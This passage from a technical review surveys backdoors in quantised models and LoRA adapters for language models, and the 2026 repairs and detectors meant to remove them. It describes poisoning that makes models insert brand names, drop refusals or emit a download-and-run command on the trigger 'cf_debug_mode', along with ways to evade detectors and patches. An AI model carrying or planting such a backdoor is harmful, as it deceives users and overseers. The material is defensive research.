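The trigger already worked 79.3% of the time on the car model, which the attacker had never touched. This may explain why training against the worst prompt succeeds where subtraction fails, since it also targets such inherited weaknesses. The method is therefore closest to adversarial training, and only partly a way of removing a backdoor.

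### Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

Developers often quantise a model before using it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that each takes 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. An attacker can exploit this step with a quantisation-conditioned backdoor. The published full-precision model behaves normally even on triggered inputs, but the rounded version responds to the trigger as the attacker intended. Anyone who tests the model only before quantising it will not find the backdoor. In language models, rounding alone can activate the backdoor, without any special input.

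Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, treat the change made by rounding as a task vector. If $W$ is the full-precision model and $Q(W)$ the quantised one, then

$$\delta = Q(W) - W .$$

Their method, QVec, moves the weights the other way before quantising, and deploys the result:

$$W' = W - \alpha\delta, \qquad \widetilde W = Q(W').$$

The defender performs the rounding and so can compute the suspect direction exactly, which the other defenders in this line of work cannot do. The defender needs no trigger, clean version of the model or training.

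Suppose, for example, that a trigger adds the sum of four weights, each 0.06, to a network's output of 1. The output is then 1.24, below the 1.3 at which the attacker's label wins. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns each weight into 0.1, which raises the output to 1.4 and activates the backdoor. Here $\delta$ is 0.04 for each weight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the corrected weights are 0.04, which round to 0, and the backdoor disappears. With $\alpha = 0.2$, they are 0.052, which still round to 0.1, so the backdoor remains.

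For a rounding step $s$, the correction changes the rounded value of every weight whose rounding error exceeds $\tfrac{s}{2(1+\alpha)}$. If the errors are evenly spread, that is a share $\tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$ of all weights, or a third at $\alpha = 0.5$. QVec therefore amounts to rounding the weights with the largest rounding errors the other way, and it does not depend on interpreting $\delta$ as a malicious task. The repaired model is also a less accurate copy of the original, since many weights no longer take their nearest rounded value.

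Yang and colleagues allow clean accuracy to fall by up to 2% or 5%. The table uses the 2% limit and an attack adapted from work on language models. LAC is a rival defence that corrects the model's internal activity after quantisation. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Network, dataset and precision | No defence | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 94.3% / 97.5% | 93.5% / 0.5% | 93.3% / 0.5% |
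| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 93.7% / 97.5% | 93.2% / 0.6% | 92.5% / 0.7% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, 8-bit | 60.3% / 98.0% | 59.6% / 0.5% | 59.1% / 0.05% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, 4-bit | 58.8% / 96.6% | 57.6% / 1.6% | No repair found |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 92.9% / 97.3% | 89.0% / 5.4% | 90.9% / 18.2% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet, 4-bit | 32.6% / 98.2% | 20.4% / 36.7% | 32.4% / 1.7% |

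At 8 bits, QVec matches LAC. At 4 bits, where each rounding step is larger, the results vary. For one network no value of $\alpha$ met the accuracy limit, so the method fell back to $\alpha = 0$, which leaves the backdoor in place. With the looser limit, the same network had an ASR of 10.0%.

These may be best-case figures. The paper's algorithm picks the $\alpha$ with the lowest ASR among those that pass the accuracy limit. The defender in the paper's threat model could not make that choice, because they have no triggered inputs.

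The experiments on language models used Gemma-2B and StarCoder-1B. In one attack on Gemma-2B, the quantised model inserted a planted keyword in 80% to 93% of its answers, and QVec reduced this to 0.07% for all three kinds of quantisation. In another, the quantised model refused harmless requests up to 60.7% of the time, and QVec reduced this to between 3.4% and 10.3%, compared with 1.6% to 2.7% for the full-precision model. After quantisation, StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 2.7% to 4.7% of the time, and QVec raised this to between 77% and 90%.

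Adding random noise to the weights before quantising matched or beat QVec in some tests. It brought the keyword rate to the same 0.07% as QVec in two of the three settings, and in the worst refusal case it left 3.7% where QVec left 10.3%. This would be expected if the repair works by pushing weights across rounding boundaries, since noise does that too, though less selectively. Noise did worse than QVec on StarCoder-1B and on most of the image models, where its effect depended heavily on how large the noise was.

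The correction sometimes reduced general ability. With one 4-bit format, Gemma-2B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 38.9 to 31.9 after the keyword repair. This 18% loss was well beyond the limits the researchers set for image models.

QVec does nothing against an ordinary backdoor, which is already active in full precision. It also assumes that the defender's quantisation software is trustworthy and always rounds the same way.

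### Choosing the scale and limiting the damage

| Method | What the defender needs | How the defender sets the scale | Largest loss of accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR, known trigger | 1,500 to 2,000 triggered examples with the attacker's label | Search on a validation set | 11.9 points with another model's vector (blended noise on SUN397), 9.5 points with the model's own (convolutional CLIP, patch on SUN397) |
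| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | Clean images, and sometimes the clean pre-trained model | Continue past the point where the reconstructed trigger fails, up to an accuracy limit | 6.0 points (faint stripes) |
| Subtracting a simple backdoor vector | The base model, a labelled dataset and two training runs | A fixed value, 0.1 to 0.5 in the original tests | 20.8 points on average (merge of six tasks) |
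| Linear feature path minimisation | The base model and 10,000 labelled photographs | Share of the protective model in an average | 16.5 points (satellite images), 5.0 on average |
| QVec | The quantisation procedure and a small validation set | Search within an accuracy limit | 7.0 points on MMLU |

A defender who has real triggered examples has little trouble setting the scale $\alpha$. When Abdelraheem and colleagues moved $\alpha$ by 10% in either direction for the warping trigger, ASR stayed at about 0.1% or less and clean accuracy changed by less than a point. The number of triggered examples didn't matter much either, but mixing clean images into the set worsened the trade-off between accuracy and ASR.

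Without triggered examples, most of these methods use clean accuracy to decide how much to subtract, which measures only the damage to the model's normal performance. The defender can at least check first whether a repair is needed. DECREE's reconstructed trigger patch was much larger on a clean model (14.7% of the maximum size for the smaller CLIP) than on infected ones (2.1% to 9.2%), so a defender could leave a model alone if only a large patch works as a trigger. The gap was narrowest for warping, the least visible of these triggers.

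Subtraction seems to reduce accuracy less in larger models. With the true trigger, TBAR lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points in the smaller CLIP and by 0.5 to 0.7 points in the larger one. Abdelraheem and colleagues link this to earlier findings that disentanglement grows with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Removing a backdoor reduces accuracy more when the attacker chooses the trigger to suit the model. Given the true trigger, TBAR removed BadCLIP from the larger model, leaving an ASR of 0.14%, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points, three times the loss for any ordinary trigger. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, twice the loss for the patch. An optimised trigger presumably relies on features that CLIP already uses for ordinary pictures, so subtracting them does more damage to accuracy. BadCLIP is also the backdoor whose trigger DECREE failed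 to find, so a defender who had not already caught the attack could not have started the repair.

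## 2026: removing backdoors from LoRA adapters

A defender who receives a whole fine-tuned model has to estimate which part of the weight change carries the backdoor. A LoRA adapter is a separate file, so a defender who trusts the base model has the attacker's entire weight change. Deleting the adapter removes the backdoor, but also the skill the user wanted. Repairs published in 2026 are meant to keep the skill. Several stopped the backdoor from working, but in a test on a small language model, the backdoor usually returned after one pass of training on five poisoned examples.

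### What an adapter adds to the weights

LoRA keeps each weight matrix $W$ of the base model frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside it. For an input $x$, the module's output becomes

$$(W + \beta BA)\,x .$$

$A$ turns the input into a short list of $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $B$ turns that list into a change in the output. The factor $\beta$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 896 by 896 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 14,336 trainable numbers instead of 802,816. The product $\beta BA$ is the task vector for that matrix.

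Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, set $B$ to zero in their infected adapters. ASR fell from 60–100% to zero, confirming that the adapter holds the whole backdoor.

Adapters are easy to share because they are small. One for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model itself. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that people rarely adopt a whole language model from an unknown publisher but will try an unknown adapter, because doing so takes almost no effort.

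*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, showed how little poisoned data an attacker needs. The group trained a coding adapter and a maths adapter for Llama-2-7B, with poisoned examples making up 1% to 2% of the training data. One backdoor made the model negative about Joe Biden, and the other made it mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. The infected coding adapter mentioned Amazon in 85% of those answers, while the clean one never did. The two scored almost the same on a coding test (0.194 and 0.198).

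### Averaging products and averaging factors

Suppose a defender wants to dilute an infected adapter, $(B_2, A_2)$, with a clean one, $(B_1, A_1)$. Averaging the products is the same as averaging the two full models:

$$\tfrac12\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2).$$

Averaging the factors first gives a different result:

$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1).$$

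The infected and clean products now each have a weight of a quarter instead of a half. With $n$ adapters, each product has a weight of $1/n^2$, so apart from the cross terms, the result is the ordinary average divided by $n$, and the backdoor is no weaker relative to the adapter's useful skill.

The cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, combine one adapter's response to the input with the other's effect on the output. In a rank-1 example, the clean adapter responds only to ordinary text and raises the correct answer's score by 1, while the infected adapter responds only to the trigger and raises the score of the attacker's answer by 1. If the defender averages the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, the trigger raises the attacker's score by ½ and ordinary text does not change it. If the defender averages the factors, the trigger raises the attacker's score by ¼, but so does ordinary text without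 the trigger.

The cross terms also depend on an arbitrary choice of factors. Reversing the signs of both $B_2$ and $A_2$ leaves the infected adapter's behaviour unchanged but reverses both cross terms, so ordinary text would lower the attacker's score by ¼. An attacker could also multiply $B_2$ by ten and divide $A_2$ by ten, which would make $B_2A_1$ ten times larger without affecting the adapter on its own. A defender who averages adapters should therefore average the products $B_iA_i$. Storing the result as an adapter requires a higher rank, up to the sum of the adapters' ranks, but merging it into the base weights avoids this.

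### Merging infected adapters with clean ones

Liu and colleagues merged an infected adapter with a clean one for a different skill. They summed the LoRA factors without averaging them, $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$, so $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ both kept their full strength. In the table, positivity is a score from 0 to 100 that GPT-3.5 gave to answers about Joe Biden.

| Infected adapter | Measure | Infected adapter alone | Merged with a clean adapter | Two clean adapters merged |
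|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Positivity | 31.8 | 45.4 | 78.3 |
| Coding | Positivity | 29.7 | 60.0 | 78.3 |
| Maths | Answers mentioning Amazon | 92.5% | 80% | 0% |
| Coding | Answers mentioning Amazon | 85% | 55% | 0% |

Every backdoor became weaker but kept working. The cross terms or the clean adapter's own influence on the answers must have interfered, because nothing diluted the infected product. True averaging should weaken a backdoor further, as Arora and colleagues found with LoRA-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models in 2024, though *LoBAM* showed that an attacker can compensate by amplifying the malicious weights.

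The team also tried a "defensive" adapter, trained on harmless answers to questions that contained the trigger. Merging it with the infected maths adapter raised positivity from 31.8 to 48.0 and cut the Amazon rate from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the training data weakened the backdoors further but did not eliminate them, and the maths score held up. The result is modest because the defender had to know the trigger.

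Liu and colleagues got better results by removing the feed-forward modules from the infected maths adapter. The Amazon rate fell to 35%, and positivity rose to 68.7, near the 76.2 of a clean adapter. The maths score did not fall, so most of the backdoor was evidently in modules that the maths skill did not need.

An attacker can exploit this separation. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a merge of two adapters for a Qwen model with four billion weights. The backdoor adapter changed only feed-forward modules, and a clean adapter for common-sense questions changed only attention modules. Merging them lowered the model's refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10% and changed its accuracy on the clean task by about a point. Adapters that change different modules produce no cross terms, and adding them dilutes neither.

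### Steering the model back towards refusal

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defends against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It uses the trusted base model as a reference for how the adapted model should behave. The defence relies on the refusal direction, which at each layer is the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones.

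Let $r_l^b$ be this direction at layer $l$ of the base model and $r_l^p$ the same direction with the adapter attached. Their measure of stability is the cosine between the two:

$$s_l = \frac{\langle r_l^b,\ r_l^p\rangle}{\|r_l^b\|\,\|r_l^p\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the adapter has not turned the refusal direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, a clean maths adapter turned it moderately, and five backdoored adapters turned it much further. This is expected, because all five had learned to answer harmful requests. An adapter with a backdoor that inserts a brand name might turn the refusal direction no further than a clean adapter does.

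The repair has three steps:

1. Scale the base model's refusal direction to length 1 and call it $b_l$.
2. Take the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to $b_l$, scale it to length 1 and call it $\hat o_l$.
3. While the model is running, add a fixed amount of both to the activations $h_l$ in the last eight layers:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + 1.1\,b_l + 0.6\,\hat o_l .$$

Building the patch took about 15 seconds for Llama-3-8B. The patch does not change the weights, so it is not strictly a weight-space repair, and anyone who loads the adapter without it gets the backdoor.

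Huo and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on school maths problems or common-sense questions, and poisoned 5% of the data for the maths adapters. The five attacks used different kinds of trigger, including a fixed word, a trigger in several parts and a set of alternative triggers. The table gives accuracy on the adapter's task and then ASR, averaged over the attacks.

| Model | Maths, no repair | Maths, patched | Common sense, no repair | Common sense, patched |
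|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% / 76.8% | 70.3% / 39.0% | 82.4% / 73.5% | 82.5% / 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% / 73.7% | 69.2% / 40.2% | 79.7% / 75.4% | 80.2% / 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7% / 78.2% | 57.4% / 50.1% | 80.2% / 78.6% | 79.9% / 71.1% |

The patch reduced accuracy only slightly, but even at its best average the backdoor still worked 39% of the time. It hardly helped on Mistral with common-sense questions. Fine-tuning, pruning and a method that regularises the model on clean data did worse on the maths adapters, each changing the average ASR by at most 3.5 points.

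The results depended heavily on which layers were steered. Steering the middle layers reduced ASR to zero, but maths accuracy also fell to zero. Steering every layer gave an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of zero. A model that cannot solve any maths problem is unlikely to give useful harmful answers, so almost any response other than a refusal probably counts as a successful attack. The patch also pushes every answer towards refusal, with or without the trigger. Tests on maths and multiple-choice questions would reveal little about whether the model had become too quick to refuse ordinary requests.

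An attacker who expects the patch can penalise changes to the refusal direction during training. With this penalty, the ASR of the fixed-word backdoor after patching was 60.6%, compared with 21.2% without it. Across the five attacks, the patch reduced ASR by an average of 21.5% of its starting value with the penalty, compared with 55.6% without it.

### Removing one direction from each module

Fu and Gao studied repairs that change the adapter's weights. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, less than a tenth as many as the models Huo and colleagues repaired. They trained rank-8 adapters on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a code comment containing "cf_debug_mode", and the planted response was a command that downloads and runs a script.

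Their basic repair looks for the direction in which a module's output moves when a trigger appears:

1. Run 12 clean instructions through the model, then run each again with six different endings, such as possible triggers.
2. For each of the 168 modules, record how much each ending changes the adapter's output, which gives 72 difference vectors.
3. Subtract the average from these vectors and find the direction $u$ along which they vary most.
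4. Remove that direction from $B$, leaving $B' = (I - uu^{\top})B$.

Suppose a module has two outputs and $u$ is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. A column of $B$ equal to $(2,\ 1)$ has a component of $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$ along $u$. Subtracting $2u$ leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, and the adapter can no longer move the output along $u$. The subtraction also removes anything useful the column did in that direction.

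The repair takes under five seconds and involves no training. On 50 new instructions with 20 different endings each, ASR fell from 70.3% to zero. Each module needs its own direction. In a smaller test, using one shared direction for all modules of the same output size reduced ASR only from 60.4% to 24.2%.

The repair also brought ASR to zero on Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and on InternLM2.5-1.8B. It failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the training trigger still worked every time. That model's adapter had spread the backdoor over all eight of its directions, and Fu and Gao had to shrink all of $B$ to 30% of its size to stop it.

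### How much the defender needs to know

The team repeated the repair with four levels of knowledge, using an adapter with three triggers, each with its own planted response. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a set of reference answers, so lower is better.

| Endings the defender used | ASR, real triggers | ASR, 1,000 new inputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.4% | 61.8% | 124.4 |
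| All three triggers and three generic strings | 0% | 0% | 29.1 |
| One of the three triggers | 0% | 0.1% | 33.7 |
| Six guessed strings, such as "###" and "[ADMIN]" | 0% | 0% | 42.3 |
| Six polite phrases, such as "thank you" | 0% | 0% | 35.0 |

It is surprising that "thank you" works as well as the real triggers. Fu and Gao explain this by the shape of $B$. Let $\delta$ be the change that an ending makes to the list of numbers passing from $A$ to $B$. $B$ stretches some directions of $\delta$ more than others. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are its two largest stretching factors, and $\theta$ is the angle between the output change $B\delta$ and the output direction that $B$ stretches most, then

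$$\tan\theta \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\cdot\frac{\|\delta_{\text{rest}}\|}{|\delta_1|},$$

where $\delta_1$ is the part of $\delta$ that $B$ stretches most and $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. The more one direction dominates $B$, the more every output change leans towards it, whatever the ending.

Fu and Gao checked the inequality on 11,880 cases, and it always held. Because the inequality is a theorem, this check does not show that it explains the result. The median angle for a single ending was about 54 degrees, a loose alignment. The direction computed from all 72 differences together was much closer to the direction that $B$ stretches most, with a median cosine of 0.92 for polite phrases and 0.88 for endings that included the real trigger.

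In effect, the repair removes the strongest direction of each $B$, whatever that direction does. Deleting the largest component of $B$ without running any prompts also brought ASR to zero, though it changed the weights more. The repair therefore damages clean adapters too. When the team applied it to one that made the model reply briefly, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, close to the base model's 141.

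The repair may also remove much of an infected adapter's skill. In the main experiment, perplexity was 23.3 after the repair and 24.6 with the adapter deleted. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the repaired model scored 38.3% and the base model 38.7%, so the repair did no general harm, but the adapter brought no gain either. The repaired model did better on answer format, using the required one 91.7% of the time, against 83.3% for the base model. With another adapter, whose required format conflicted with the planted response, the repair lowered use of that format from 100% to 86%.

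The repair did not fully disable some kinds of trigger. With polite phrases as the endings, it left an ASR of 54.2% for a trigger based on sentence structure and 8.3% for a clause placed before or inside the instruction. Ordinary business phrases stopped working as triggers entirely. A stronger version, which removes six directions from $B$ and six from $A$, reduced the ASR to zero for every type, but it also removed about two thirds of $B$, measured by its overall size.

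### When the backdoor comes back

Fu and Gao tested whether the repair had erased the backdoor by merging the repaired adapter into the base model, attaching a new adapter and training it on five poisoned examples. They ran the same test on two other repairs from October 2026. Li and Kim's method projects a direction out of both sides of the product $BA$. NEEDLE, by Kim, Lampos and Drayson, removes the backdoor direction but keeps the direction that clean inputs use most. The table shows ASR on 12 test instructions before the new training and after one and two passes over the five examples.

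| Starting point | Before | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never infected | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean adapter, trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |
| One direction removed from $B$ | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Li and Kim's method, two versions | 0% | 91.7%, 97.2% | 100% |
| NEEDLE | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from $B$ and $A$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, plus part of a clean adapter | 0% | 0% | 25% |

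After three passes, ASR was 100% in every row. After one pass, most repaired models had learned the backdoor but the base model had not, which is evidence that the repairs left some trace of the backdoor.

How fast the backdoor returns seems to depend on how much of the response to the trigger remains. When the team removed directions from both factors in six successive rounds, the remaining response fell from 58% of its original size after the first round to 12% after the last, and the one-pass ASR fell from 100% to zero. The overall size of the weight change did not matter. Random noise more than doubled the infected adapter's size but left the one-pass ASR at 100%, while randomly rotating the adapter's output directions brought the rate to zero without changing its size.

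NEEDLE failed before any new training because the main backdoor direction and the main clean direction overlapped heavily in these adapters. Their average squared cosine was 0.55, so protecting the clean direction also preserved about half of the backdoor direction. Abdelraheem and colleagues had found that they could subtract backdoors from CLIP with little harm to its other abilities, but an adapter with only eight directions per module has less room to keep backdoor and clean directions apart.

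Fu and Gao report that LoRA-Patch also failed the test, but they tested a weight edit based on it, which removes the backdoor direction from $B$ and adds some of a clean direction. The result does not apply to Huo and colleagues' original method, which steers activations and does not change the weights.

The method in the last row of the table needs a clean adapter to supply the added part. In a larger test with 50 instructions and three runs, the two-pass ASR was 43%, about the same as the clean adapter's 42%, so the defender could simply use the clean adapter instead. When the added part came from an adapter trained on only 100 clean examples, the ASR was 81%.

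Like Min and colleagues' retraining of repaired image classifiers, this test is mainly diagnostic. Five poisoned examples also planted the backdoor in the untouched base model by the second pass, so an incomplete repair saved the attacker only one pass. The danger is greater for a user who keeps fine-tuning a repaired model on data from the adapter's source, but that training would normally mix the poisoned examples with many clean ones, unlike the experiment.

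Another reason for caution is that the small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to give the planted response to many endings it had never seen. Its ASR across 20 such endings was 60.4%, compared with 5.4% and 12.9% for the two largest Qwen models. A backdoor that so many endings trigger may be easier to find with arbitrary endings. The evidence on retraining is also more limited for larger models. Removing one direction failed the one-pass test at 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Removing six directions from both factors passed at 1.5 billion but failed on InternLM2.5-1.8B, where the one-pass ASR was again 100%.

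### Screening adapters before repairing them

Because removing directions also damages clean adapters, Fu and Gao recommend first checking whether an adapter is infected. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) checks for infection without running the model, by computing the singular values of $BA$, which are the strengths of its separate components. In infected adapters, a few components tend to dominate, which fits Fu and Gao's finding that one direction often accounts for most of the response to a trigger.

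The detector computes five statistics for each of four attention matrices, such as the share of the strongest component and how evenly strength is spread, and feeds the 20 numbers into a simple classifier. The researchers trained one detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 infected adapters. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters from its family, 50 clean and 50 infected.

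That perfect score comes from a narrow test. The new infected adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, the word "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and every adapter changed a single layer. A defender also needs a labelled collection of adapters for each new model family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not study attackers who know about the detector, but suggest that such an attacker could spread the malicious change over more components. The detector examines only attention matrices, so an attacker could also evade it by putting the backdoor only in the feed-forward modules, as in the Qwen merge above.
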